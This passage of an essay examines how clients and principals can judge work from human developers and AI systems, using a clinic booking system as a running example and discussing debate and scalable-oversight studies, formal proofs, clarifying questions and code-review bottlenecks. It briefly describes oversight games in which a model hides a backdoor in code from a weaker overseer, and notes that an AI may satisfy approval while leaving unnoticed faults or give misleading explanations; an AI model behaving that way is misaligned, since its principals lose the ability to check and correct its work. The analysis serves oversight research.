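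Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of check in mind. Apollo 11's safe return showed that the mission had succeeded, but not how dangerous the spacecraft was. Nine months later, an oxygen tank exploded on the way to the moon during Apollo 13. Similarly, a single booking shows the manager that patients can book online, but knowing that no outsider can reach the records requires ruling out every way in. Paulson's and DirectedEvolution's examples mostly involve easy checks, where one observation is enough. Wentworth mostly worries about products that do what the buyer asked and also do something else.

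### Three ways of missing a danger

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives three examples of products whose buyers overlook a danger, each for a different reason. The man with the garage fusion generator would have understood the danger immediately if he had thought to ask about it.

Wentworth's medieval lord would not be safe even with an AI that warned him without being asked. The lord is at war with someone who has learned to make gunpowder, and he watches the enemy's technologist run water through a heap of dung and mix the result with coal and brimstone. This looks no more dangerous to him than a shaman's ceremony. Suppose one AI tells the lord that the powder will explode, and another says that the ceremony lets the enemy see distant places. Even with the right question and the right answer in front of him, he cannot tell which AI is right. He could listen to them debate and still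 not know, because following the arguments takes chemistry that he would need years to learn.

The lord could test a small amount of the powder, which is how people who knew no chemistry learned about gunpowder. Wentworth replies that the lord would then be mixing explosives in his own yard, following a procedure he doesn't understand from an AI that may not be friendly. That worry is fair if the experiment itself could be a trap. But many claims have harmless tests, and someone who can't follow an argument can often still watch what happens. The example shows that explanation alone may not let someone recognize a good result, which is a problem for anyone hoping to rely on AI systems to explain their work.

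Drivers could feel that leaded petrol made their engines run more smoothly, but the damage to people's minds took decades to appear and was spread over whole populations. According to Wentworth, no laboratory test of the fuel would have revealed this damage unless the test had run for decades on a large scale. The case is less clear-cut than he suggests, because doctors already knew that lead was a poison, and some of them publicly opposed the additive in the 1920s after workers who made it had died. People at the time had grounds for suspicion but could not measure the harm to the public, and the companies selling the fuel could point to the lack of proof. Any buyer who waits for visible harm before rejecting a product is in the same position when the harm comes late.

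Prototypes help with none of the three, since the generator runs, the ceremony looks harmless, and the engine is quieter than before.

### How much poor recognition costs

Buyers' recognition is usually neither perfect nor absent, and a small calculation shows what difference its quality makes. Suppose that a share *b* of a developer's versions are bad. The customer accepts every good version, catches a share *c* of the bad ones and sends those back. Out of all the versions she sees, she accepts 1 − *bc*, and this includes the *b*(1 − *c*) that are bad without her noticing. The bad share of what she accepts is therefore

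*b*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *bc*).

Suppose 20 of every 100 versions are bad and the customer accepts all the good ones. A customer who catches 90 per cent of the bad versions accepts 82 in total, of which 2 (about 2.4 per cent) are bad. If the customer catches only 30 per cent, 14 of the 94 accepted versions (about 15 per cent) are bad.

Trying again does not help the second customer. Each new version has the same chance of being bad and she has the same chance of missing it, so 15 per cent of what she finally accepts is bad, however many rounds she pays for. Her developer would also look better to anyone who judged developers by how quickly they satisfied their customers. She sends back 6 versions in 100, while the sharper customer sends back 18, so her projects finish sooner and she complains less.

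The customer would be better off if the developer made fewer mistakes. To bring her figure down to 2.4 per cent without improving her judgement, the developer would have to cut the share of bad versions from 20 per cent to about 3.5. Capable AI systems might do this on many tasks, and poor recognition would then matter less. But the calculation assumes that all bad versions are equally easy to catch, and a system trained to win its principal's approval may have eliminated mainly the mistakes its principal notices.

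### Experiments with weaker judges

Researchers can measure how often a judge catches errors by using questions whose answers they already know. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues gave two language models a story and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. A judge who had not seen the story then tried to pick the correct answer. Without any help, model judges were right 48 per cent of the time and human judges 60 per cent. After a debate, the figures were 76 and 88 per cent. The judges could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted, which put them in roughly the position of a clinic manager hearing two developers argue about code that she can't see.

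These judges lacked information but could understand it, which the medieval lord could not. Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of gap, in information and in ability, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), where weaker models judged stronger ones on questions about texts, mathematics, programming and logic. Debate always did better than "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Debate also did better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When everyone had the same information and the judge was only less able, debate had mixed results against the judge answering alone. This is discouraging for the lord, although it's only one study, and the models in both experiments are now old.

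*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels and colleagues, examines how the success of oversight changes as the gap in ability between overseer and overseen grows. Models of different strengths played four games in which one player oversees another that is trying to get something past it. In Backdoor Code, for example, one model hides a flaw in a program and the other looks for it. The researchers related performance in each game to the models' general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten times out of eleven. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed through a chain of models, each overseeing a somewhat stronger one. With a total gap of 400 points, the calculated success rate was 51.7 per cent in a debate game, 13.5 per cent in the party game Mafia, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent in Wargames.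 The rates fell further as the overseen system got stronger.

The researchers derived these percentages from curves fitted to artificial games, so they are not forecasts for a real AI company. The differences between the games are more informative. The same gap in ability gave the overseer an even chance of success in one game and about a one-in-ten chance in others, which is consistent with the idea that whether a weaker judge can oversee a stronger system depends on the task. Finding a deliberately hidden flaw was among the hardest tasks for the overseer, and it is the closest of the four to checking the clinic's software for security holes.

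All three studies are limited to questions with known answers, because researchers needed those answers to score the judge. The principals who most need help face questions that nobody can yet answer, and researchers can only hope that a judge who does well on the first kind of question does about as well on the second.

### Tests, references and second opinions

Customers who can't easily judge a result have ways to compensate, and principals can use most of them too. One is testing, which can expose a rare fault early. Two patients might not try to book the same slot for a month, but a program can send a thousand booking requests at once and count how many succeed. But somebody has to think of that test, and the manager probably wouldn't. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* mentions a reader who asked whether people could test code without knowing anything about programming, and it invites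 software engineers to explain why "does it work?" is not the only important question. One reason is that a working program can be so tangled that nobody will be able to change it next year.

References from earlier customers cover only what those customers could judge. Another clinic can report that its system has never double-booked anyone, but its receptionists can't judge the security of the records any better than receptionists elsewhere, so even ten such references would be very little evidence that the records are secure. Benchmark scores for AI models are more useful than such references when the people who set the tasks had a reliable way to mark the answers.

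A customer might instead look for a developer good enough not to need checking. The programmer and essayist Paul Graham thinks the customer would then have the same trouble judging the developer. In *Great Hackers*, Graham (2004) describes what he calls the design paradox: a company cannot get beautiful products just by hiring a great designer, because managers without taste cannot recognise one. Portfolios don't help people who can't see what is good in them, and he thinks awards mostly follow fashion and connections. He thinks great programmers are just as hard to recognise, and he advises managers who cannot program to give up. In another essay, he writes that people's confidence in their ability to recognise good design is uncorrelated with the ability itself, or perhaps negatively correlated.

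Graham bases all this on his own career, without data, and he is too pessimistic about products that people can judge by using them. A manager with no taste could hire five designers, have a hundred users try the results, and keep the designer whose version they liked best. Few companies do this because it means paying for four failures, though Graham himself says that even good programmers can identify each other only by working together. He once thought a friend was "a complete idiot" and later considered him a great hacker. With AI systems, a principal can run such trials cheaply, giving the same small job to a dozen models and comparing the results in an hour. This gets her around the design paradox for anything she can judge by using it, but not for security holes.

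A customer would want a second opinion on results she can't judge herself. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's account, an expert is less tempted to cheat when customers can consult someone else, because the expert knows that some of them will leave. But someone has to pay for every diagnosis twice. AI nearly removes this drawback, because five different models can review the code for less than the price of an hour with a consultant.

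Five reviewers catch many more bad versions than one if they make different mistakes. If each independently catches 30 per cent of bad versions and never objects to a good one, together they miss 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, of the bad ones. The share of bad versions among those the customer accepts then falls from 15 per cent with one reviewer to 4 per cent with five. If all five have the same blind spots, the share stays at 15 per cent, but the customer becomes more confident because five reviewers have approved the system.

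Models share some blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had made them. Answering test questions differs from reviewing code, so this doesn't tell us how often the manager's five reviewers would miss the same faults. But she should expect a result somewhere between 4 and 15 per cent, and she cannot assume that better models will bring it closer to 4. A human security specialist who has worked with other tools and learned from other mistakes may add more than a sixth model, even if he catches fewer faults on his own.

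The customer can also watch the work or hold the seller liable for the outcome. A driver who asks to see the old part knows at least that the mechanic replaced it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that, in theory and under some further assumptions, either protection is enough to keep experts honest. Dulleck and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 936 people playing sellers and customers. Making sellers liable for doing too little helped a great deal, while letting customers verify which treatment they had received had at most a small effect. A principal who reads the full record of an AI's actions is relying on verification, the protection that worked less well. But liability also depends on the customer noticing the harm, because a clinic that never learns of the stolen records will never make a claim.

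### What a machine-checked proof settles

A formal proof comes closest to letting a customer judge the result perfectly. The developer states a property in a mathematical language and writes a proof that the program has it, and a small, well-tested proof checker verifies each step. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or whether they are honest. The clinic could demand a proof that the program never gives a doctor overlapping appointments, without needing to understand any of the steps.

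Suppose an AI company released several hundred mathematics manuscripts written by one of its models, far more than any one mathematician could review carefully in a year. Suppose also that many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. A reader who couldn't follow the argument in one of these manuscripts could still find out whether the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms. Readers would have to check the arguments in the other manuscripts themselves, and they might miss an error.

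Even when Lean accepts a proof, someone has to compare the formal theorem with the claim in the manuscript, because a mistake in a definition can make a theorem trivially true. If a developer's definition of "appointment" accidentally excluded everything patients book online, she could prove that online appointments never overlap, because under her definition there are none. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or useful. But a theorem is usually much shorter than its proof, so an expert has perhaps one page to read carefully instead of fifty. This is a large gain, and it holds even if the author is far more capable than the reader.

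The clinic would gain in the same way, because the manager can understand "no doctor has two overlapping appointments" without any mathematics. But she may later find that her doctors like to see a mother and her baby together, and that the system now refuses to book them. A proof about security is harder to ask for, since the developer first has to state what an attacker can do. If the developer doesn't consider that an attacker might read a password off a note on the reception desk, the proof will be valid, but someone who reads the note could still get into the records.

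## What customer and developer already share

Customers leave most of what they need out of their specifications, and this often works because the developer already knows much of it. If the clinic's manager demanded a proof that appointments never overlap, a developer who had ever taken a baby to the doctor might remind her that a mother and baby sometimes need overlapping appointments. The optimistic argument depends on this shared context, which has several parts. An AI may have plenty of one part and almost none of another.

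### What the clinic never had to say

Of everything the two share, common human experience lets the customer leave the most unsaid. The manager never told the developer to send reminders in the daytime, because they both knew that patients sleep at night. In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan give the example of asking a friend for coffee. The friend will pour a cup or buy one, and won't come back with raw beans or a cup taken from a stranger. Nobody could list everything the friend must not do. Schneier and Raghavan also borrow a joke from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant.

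Knowledge of the trade is what people in one line of work know and others don't. The clinic's developer had never worked for a clinic before. A developer who had built booking systems for ten clinics would probably have known that they hold back slots for patients who wake up ill, and would have included those slots without the manager asking.

Even that experienced developer wouldn't have known how this particular organisation worked. She couldn't have guessed that one of the four doctors visits a nursing home on Thursday afternoons, or that the receptionists give thirty minutes to the man who needs an interpreter.

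A customer can keep requests short when the developer remembers their earlier work together. "Do it like the reminder screen" is enough for the developer who built that screen. After the first version failed, the developer also remembered that the manager had approved a plan with a serious omission, so she took the next plan to the receptionists.

A developer's habit of asking when unsure can make up for gaps in everything else she and the customer share. If the plan doesn't cover a patient who cancels five minutes before an appointment, a good developer calls the front desk. But she has to notice that she doesn't know, and she never asked about the morning slots because nothing in the ten pages looked unfinished.

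### Moving the customer into the developers' room

Extreme Programming (XP), one of the early agile methods, tried to supply missing context by having a customer sit with the programmers full-time. Kent Beck, who introduced the method, lists this practice in *Embracing Change with Extreme Programming*. The programmers worked from "stories", short descriptions of what the software should do, with the details left out on purpose. According to *The Customer is Always Available*, a page of XP rules, they were to get those details by talking to the customer, who would also help test the result.

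Extreme Programming came out of a payroll project at the car maker Chrysler. Fowler (2004), in *C3*, recalls that the project restarted under Beck in 1996 after failing to reach a stable state, and that a year later the software was paying about ten thousand people. Chrysler stopped new development in 1999, before the system had taken over the rest of the payroll. Keefer (2002), in *Extreme Programming Considered Harmful for Reliable Software Development*, says the plan had been to pay 87,000 employees. Keefer, who declares his bias against much of the method, also cites a team member's report that the first person in the customer's role burned out and left after a few months. Chrysler could not adequately replace that person.

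The evidence is too thin to conclude that the project failed because it lost its customer. Fowler, who worked on it part-time until late 1996, had seen no well-informed analysis of its cancellation. The programmers also had direct access to the payroll staff, as Kelly, in *Correction*, learned from one of them, so they did not depend on one person for everything. An unsigned C2 Wiki discussion, *Was Chrysler Comprehensive Compensation Success*, repeats a rumour that the second customer never thought anyone really meant to extend the system to the remaining employees. If so, he and the programmers had sat together without agreeing on what the project was for.

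Field studies provide better evidence about the role. Martin, Biddle and Noble (2004) ran a series of case studies of XP projects and found customers under so much pressure and stress that the researchers doubted whether people could keep the job up. Besides answering the programmers, the customer had to deal with funders and end users, and keep the trust of both the programmers and the business. Angela Martin's thesis, *The Role of Customers in Extreme Programming Projects*, reports that teams considered an on-site customer a drastic improvement on working from documents. It also reports that the customers worked long hours, and that "the customer" was always several people, who between them covered ten roles, including "Political Advisor".

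The clinic's manager could have sat with the developer for three months and still missed the morning slots, because she doesn't work at the front desk. *XP customer practices* (Martin, Biddle and Noble, 2009) describes several practices that successful teams used to support their customers. The name of one, "Programmer On-site", suggests that the programmer goes to where the customer works instead. A developer who spent one morning behind the clinic's desk would have seen the receptionists refuse to give away a free slot.

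These studies describe what customers and teams experienced but don't measure how much better the software was. They suggest that building shared context takes a lot of time, and that most of the work falls on the customer.

### What an AI starts with

An AI trained on a large part of what people have written has learned more about most trades than the clinic's developer had. Its training text very likely included the fact that clinics reserve appointments for urgent cases, and the AI might suggest this before anybody asks. It has also learned from text that patients sleep at night and that babies come to appointments with their parents, but it won't necessarily apply this knowledge when it matters.

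An AI starts out knowing almost nothing about this clinic, but it can learn some things that a human developer would not have the patience to find. If the manager scans a year of the paper diary, the AI could notice that a few slots stay empty until eight each morning and fill within the hour, and it might infer the receptionists' unspoken rule about them. It could not learn from the diary why one patient always gets thirty minutes, unless somebody had noted there that the patient needs an interpreter.

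An AI remembers only the earlier work that the AI company and the principal have arranged for it to keep. A developer remembers the first version's failure a year later without any such arrangement. But she may have left her firm by then, while an AI's notes can survive a change of model.

In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how much context people expect an AI to share with them. They asked 16 professionals, all experienced users of AI, to imagine managing a team with a new member and to describe a project that would take a few months. Each wrote one description for a human colleague and one for a capable AI, spending twenty minutes on each. The researchers varied which version came first because they wanted to compare the two.

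The descriptions for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for the colleague averaged 175. Participants gave the colleague a goal and let the colleague decide how to reach it, but all of them prescribed in detail what the AI should produce. Half also told the AI which sources to use, and many set points at which it had to stop and report. The researchers compare the first approach to handing over a compass and the second to laying railway tracks. One participant, planning a home renovation, told the AI to consult the city's planning department. He would not have told a human expert this, because he would hire only someone who already knew to go there. Another feared that an AI told to "use a database" would pick a powerful one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something simple.

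Shared context explains only part of the difference in length. Participants also wrote less for colleagues because they did not want to waste their colleagues' time or insult them, whereas they were happy to give an AI thousands of files. Nobody carried out the projects, so the study records what participants believed an AI needed. The shorter description might have worked just as well. The participants all worked in technical or design jobs at the same large technology company, and the models they had in mind, such as GPT-5, are no longer the strongest.

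The comparison is also with a colleague, who has been through the company's hiring process and knows how the company works. An outside developer starts out knowing less about the customer's organization. If the clinic's manager had written 346 words about how her front desk works, the first booking system might have been much better.

### Whether the AI asks

Many participants wanted an AI that would question them before starting work. One wished it would stop and ask, "what is it you really want?" In 2025, researchers tested whether models did anything like this.

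In *UserBench*, Qian and colleagues (2025) had models plan trips for simulated users designed to begin with a vague request and reveal their preferences gradually and indirectly. On average, the models' answers met all of a user's preferences only 20 per cent of the time. Even the best models uncovered fewer than 30 per cent of the preferences by asking. Real travellers may be more forthcoming than these simulated users, but the clinic's receptionists would not have been forthcoming either.

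Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, replaced real reports of software faults with vaguer summaries and let models question a simulated user who had the full report. The models had trouble telling incomplete requests from complete ones. When they did ask questions, they often got the information they needed, and their performance on the vague requests improved by up to 74 per cent compared with working without questions.

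A simple calculation shows why noticing is so important. Let *q* be the chance that the AI's best guess is wrong, *L* the cost of repairing the mistake, and *k* the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile when

*qL* > *k*.

Suppose a question takes two minutes of the manager's time. If the AI is 80 per cent sure how to word a reminder, and a wrong wording takes five minutes to fix, guessing loses one minute on average, so it should guess. If it is 95 per cent sure that it may delete old appointments, but restoring them would take forty hours, guessing loses two hours on average, so it should ask. An AI that has overlooked the ambiguity will set *q*, its estimated chance of being wrong, close to zero and won't ask in either case.

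The rule also has to account for the total number of questions. An AI that builds in a day what used to take three months may have three months' worth of questions. Answering two hundred questions at two minutes each would take the manager nearly seven hours, leaving her in much the same position as the customers Martin and colleagues studied. Some participants in the study by Petridis and colleagues wanted regular reports from the AI partly to slow it down so they could keep up.

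Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, offers a possible model for how an AI with broadly human-level abilities should ask for clarification. Herd describes a good employee preparing a report for the first time. Before starting, the employee repeats back which report it is, where the figures will come from and when it will be ready. If the manager mentions needing a rest, the employee doesn't cancel the day's appointments without checking. The manager can answer one summary like this more quickly than twenty separate questions, and she may spot a false assumption that the AI would never have thought to ask about. Herd argues for this as a way to design AI but does not test it.

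Models have become much more capable since the 2025 experiments, but greater ability does not by itself make a system more likely to check. Schneier and Raghavan describe how the programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's recent model Fable to find the cause of a stray scroll bar. It opened browsers, wrote its own tool for taking screenshots, built a page to reproduce the fault and set up a local server to collect measurements. It found the fault, and Willison called the model "relentlessly proactive". This is one person's experience with a harmless task, but the same approach could go wrong in a clinic full of patient records.

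### Measuring how a system takes a request

Schneier and Raghavan propose a "genie coefficient" to measure the gap between what a reasonable person would take a request to mean and what the AI did. The name refers to the genies of folklore and the Gini coefficient, economists' measure of inequality. Schneier and Raghavan distinguish between misreading a request, like buying a coffee plantation for someone who wants a cup of coffee, and achieving the right result by unacceptable means, like hacking an airline to book a seat.

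To build a test, researchers would set tasks containing a tempting shortcut or misreading that a reasonable person would reject. They could also give the same request in several situations that call for different responses. The AI would work with real tools in a sealed-off copy of a real system, and some tasks would be impossible to complete honestly. The score would reflect the AI's worst behaviour, weight each failure by the harm it would do, and penalise avoiding mistakes by refusing the job or asking the user too many questions. Researchers would test each model with different degrees of freedom to act, because its behaviour also depends on the software around it, which controls what tools it can use.

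Schneier and Raghavan only propose this kind of test and report no scores. A good one could show whether an AI applies common human experience and knowledge of a trade, but it would show much less about the clinic's own unspoken rules. An AI that built exactly what the ten-page plan described might get a perfect score. Testers could partly fix this by writing a hidden local rule into some tasks and noting whether the AI found it by asking or checking the records.

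### Knowing the clinic and following the AI

So far, the developer or the AI has been the one missing knowledge. A scanned diary, notes on earlier jobs or a few good questions can narrow that gap. Better models should help too, since they can learn more from the same material. Customers may have reasons to withhold some information, such as patients' privacy, but nothing suggests that the gap must grow as AI becomes more capable.

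The customer may also be unable to follow the reasoning behind a result, and this gap can grow as the AI becomes more capable. It can even grow as the AI learns more about the customer's situation. Suppose an AI has read ten years of a clinic's records and decides to offer some patients longer appointments, based on a pattern across forty thousand visits. The clinic's manager can't easily tell whether the decision makes sense, because the AI knows the clinic better than she does. Giving it more records would not help her.

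People who expect shared context to improve are usually thinking of the AI's knowledge of the principal, while pessimists tend to worry about the principal's understanding of the AI. Both could be right about the same system.

### How explanations fail without anyone noticing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, uses "inferential distance" in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007) to mean the number of steps of background and argument between what a listener already accepts and what a speaker wants to explain. He suggests that people expect this distance to be short because our ancestors lived in small groups whose members knew mostly the same things.

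The clinic's developer can answer some of the manager's questions in only a few steps. If the manager asks how two patients could get the same slot, the developer can explain in one or two steps that the program checked availability for both patients before it recorded either booking. Explaining why the system stores a scrambled version of each password takes a few more steps, because the manager first has to understand how a thief could use a stolen list.

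Misunderstandings accumulate over a long explanation. If the listener understands each step with probability *p*, independently of the others, she understands all *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95 per cent per step, she follows a three-step explanation 86 per cent of the time and a twenty-step one only 36 per cent. In practice the steps are not independent, and a listener who misses one can sometimes recover it from the next. But a speaker who is used to short explanations will easily overestimate how much of a long one the listener understood.

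The psychologist Elizabeth Newton demonstrated this overestimation in her 1990 doctoral research. She asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while a listener tried to name it. The tappers, who could hear the tune in their heads, predicted that listeners would name about half of the songs, but the listeners named only 3 out of 120. This is the illusion of transparency, in which a speaker believes her meaning is clearer than it is.

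In *Double Illusion of Transparency* (2007), Yudkowsky describes a case in which both sides wrongly believed they had understood each other. This is worse than Newton's case, where the listeners knew they hadn't recognised the song. Yudkowsky had been explaining probability theory in an online chat, and one of his most enthusiastic listeners was telling others that Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, was the secret of the universe. Yudkowsky noticed the problem only when the man got stuck on a later point. He went back through the earlier ones and found that the man couldn't apply the theorem to a simple question about whether a yellow fruit is a banana.

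People can be just as mistaken about how well they understand everyday things. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out step by step how the devices work. After trying, they rated their understanding lower.

The clinic's manager wrongly thought she understood from the ten-page plan how the system would behave, and the developer wrongly thought she understood how the clinic worked. The signature on the plan reinforced both beliefs. If the system had failed less visibly, the misunderstanding might have lasted for years.

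### What a customer learns from the developer

During a project, a good developer teaches the customer something about software. DeHondt and Brandyberry (2007), in *Programming in the eXtreme*, cite earlier research arguing that users who take part in development come to understand the system better as it takes shape. After a few months, the clinic's manager would still be far from able to program, but she might know why changing the length of a slot affects existing bookings, and that a request as small as adding a button sometimes takes a week's work. She could then choose between two designs once someone had explained the difference, though she could not have come up with either herself.

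The manager often needs to learn only a little from the developer's explanations, because she can also watch the system in use and the developer's reasons are seldom more than a few steps beyond what she knows. When she can't judge the result by using it, she needs to understand more of the reasoning. In those cases, an AI's explanations would have to be better than a developer's usually are.

In some ways an AI could be a better teacher. It can explain the same point in six ways without getting impatient, and can use examples from the manager's own appointment book. It could also check her understanding after every step. If she has a 95 per cent chance of following each step of a twenty-step explanation, she will follow the whole argument about 36 per cent of the time. If the AI noticed every misunderstanding and explained each missed step once more, with the same chance of success, that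 would rise to about 95 per cent. The check has to be more demanding than asking "does that make sense?", because Yudkowsky's enthusiastic listener would have said yes. The AI could describe a new situation, such as a patient who books twice under different names, and ask her to predict what the system will do before showing her.

Explaining a decision to the principal only works if the reasoning breaks down into steps she can follow. A choice based on forty thousand visits may have no short explanation, and a simplified one could leave out whatever makes the choice risky. The explanation also has to match the AI's actual grounds for the decision. If the principal can't check this, she might learn an explanation that has little to do with why the system acts as it does, and some systems may have reasons to mislead her.

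The manager also needs time to learn. A developer who works for three months gives her three months to do so, and neither can get far ahead of the other. An AI may finish the same job in a morning, and an explanation that takes her a week to absorb would become the slowest part of the project. Herd's plan, in which people question an AI closely at each stage of its development, likewise depends on its abilities growing slowly enough for them to keep asking the right questions. The manager could insist on understanding each change before the AI makes the next, but she would give up much of the speed for which she chose an AI.

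## Trying again: speed, delay and damage

If an AI can finish a booking system in a morning, the clinic's manager can throw away a complete system and have a different one the next day, which she could never do with a human developer. According to the optimistic argument, customers get usable software partly because trying again is cheap, so a tool that makes building much cheaper should strengthen that argument.

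### Testing the finished version

In 2020 Wentworth wrote a post about GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, and argued about it in the comments with John_Maxwell, whose side of the exchange appears in *All of John_Maxwell's Comments + Replies*. Maxwell had imagined training a model on projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model would learn to write a project's code from its README, the file that describes what the software does. He thought pairs of READMEs and code came close to capturing the instruction "do what I mean". Wentworth replied that handing someone a README and getting code back is one step of waterfall development, which most developers agree works very badly.

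Maxwell proposed changing the README and running the AI again. In his view, waterfall fails because programmers are slow and expensive and customers don't always know precisely what they want. Customers try intermediate versions to find out. But "if generating a final version of the software is costless", he wrote, they may as well test the final version. Wentworth replied to other parts of the argument but not to this one.

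The argument is short but good. Customers accept a prototype as a compromise because they can't afford to try the real thing. With a finished system, the receptionists could take bookings for a week alongside the paper diary and run into urgent slots, a man who needs an interpreter, and many problems that a demonstration would not have raised.

When rebuilding is cheap, people also lose some bad reasons for accepting a poor result. A clinic that has paid for three months of work will hesitate to reject the result, and a developer who did the work will defend it. The businesses in Brooks's payroll example changed their procedures to fit a package because a custom program cost too much, and many of them might now get a program that fits their procedures. The clinic's doctors could also try a doctor-first system and a time-first one for a few days each before choosing, which hardly any project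 could do when each version took a developer weeks.

Maxwell is right that much of the harm in waterfall development comes from the time and money a second attempt takes. But his conclusion depends on further attempts being "costless", and trying a version involves more than generating it.

### The time a round takes

In each round the developer builds a version, the customer reviews it, and then both may have to wait for consequences that appear only in use. If these take *b*, *r* and *w* days, then *n* rounds take

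*n*(*b* + *r* + *w*)

days. Suppose the clinic needs six rounds, the developer builds each version in ten working days, and the manager and receptionists review it in one. The project takes 66 days. An AI that builds each version in an eighth of a day, about an hour, brings this down to 6.75 days. Reviewing now accounts for 89 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that the faults in each version show only after 60 days of use.

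| | Building takes 10 days | Building takes an eighth of a day | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and review | 66 days | 6.75 days | 9.8 times |
| Building, review and 60 days of use | 426 days | 366.75 days | 1.16 times |

The same AI now makes the project only 16 per cent faster, and an even faster AI would hardly help. The limit follows from Narayanan's formula for a tool that removes part of a job. In the first case, building takes 10 of every 11 days, so removing it would make the project 11 times as fast. In the second case, building takes 10 of every 71 days, so removing it would make the project about 16 per cent faster, which the AI already does.

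The fault determines which row applies. The receptionists noticed within a week that their morning slots were gone. They would find out in January whether the system copes with a flu outbreak, and attendance might fall for a year before anyone asked why the oldest patients had stopped coming. With leaded petrol, the delay lasted decades.

Customers can shorten some of these waits. A program could run a year of old diary entries through a new booking system in a few minutes, which would reveal the January problem in July. When versions are quick to build, customers can also try several at the same time. If six similar clinics each used a different version for the same 60 days, building, using and reviewing all six would take 66.75 days, instead of 366.75 days one after another. However, no version could benefit from what people learned about the others. If all six lacked urgent slots, the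 clinics would need a second batch and another 60 days. Parallel trials work best for a customer who already knows which alternatives she wants to compare.

Maxwell's proposal may also lengthen the review, because a finished system contains more to check than a prototype. If each review takes three days instead of one, the six fast rounds take 18.75 days. That is still far less than 66 days, but the manager and receptionists spend eighteen days reviewing instead of six.

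### Where the delay goes

Software companies that use AI heavily have already run into this limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the monthly number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, by which time AI tools were writing about nine in ten pull requests.

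The number of pull requests had more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them had grown by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. People did more reviewing, but the company coped mostly by moving review to AI. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. AI reviews rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

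Careful human review was still slower in 2026 than before the rush. Among pull requests that got a written comment, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from start to finish before the rush, more than 114 hours at the peak, and more than about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more of the work skipped this kind of review.

Skipping review may have been sensible. The share of changes the company later reversed declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than expected from how busy they were. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that their measures miss undetected defects and code that has become hard to maintain. In terms of the formula, the company reduced *r*. Any faults its reviewers would have caught now have to show up during *w*, and we can't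 tell from the data how many there are.

The company was also unusually keen on AI and set no limit on what developers could spend on it. Its reviewers were programmers reading their colleagues' code, which is different work from trying out a booking screen. But both kinds of review take a person's attention, and AI had multiplied the number of things that needed it.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the code repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account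 for it. Reviewers also wrote about half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024, on both kinds of pull request.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) looks at pull requests that AI agents submitted to popular repositories. Sixty-one per cent had no recorded review, and agents wrote 72 per cent of the review comments on the rest. Some maintainers probably read the code without recording a review, so the true share of unreviewed work is lower than 61 per cent.

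A company can also use AI to review the code, as the company in He and colleagues' study largely did. This shortens the review queue, but an AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the AI that wrote the code. It also can't determine whether the clinic's receptionists like the result.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, asked how much of the extra code written with AI tools becomes software that people use. They matched the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with records of which AI tools they used. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40 per cent. The cumulative gain was 140 per cent with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180 per cent with agents that work on their own. Most of the gain disappeared before the work reached customers. MIT Sloan reports that developers using the tools started 50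 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to steps that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and values well below 1 mean that having more of one is of little use without more of the other. To see how little, suppose that AI effort *A* and human effort *H* both start at 1, carry equal weight, and combine by the formula economists commonly use. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

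*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Ten times as much AI effort with the same human effort raises output by only 26 per cent, and a thousand times as much raises it no further. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the elasticity keeps the limit low.

In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in the number of new apps but no rise in total usage. If extra attempts were helping developers discover what people want, usage might have risen too. But this is only weak evidence against the optimistic argument, because people have limited time for apps, and a clinic may use a booking system that suits it better no more than it used the old one.

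### A million lines in eleven days

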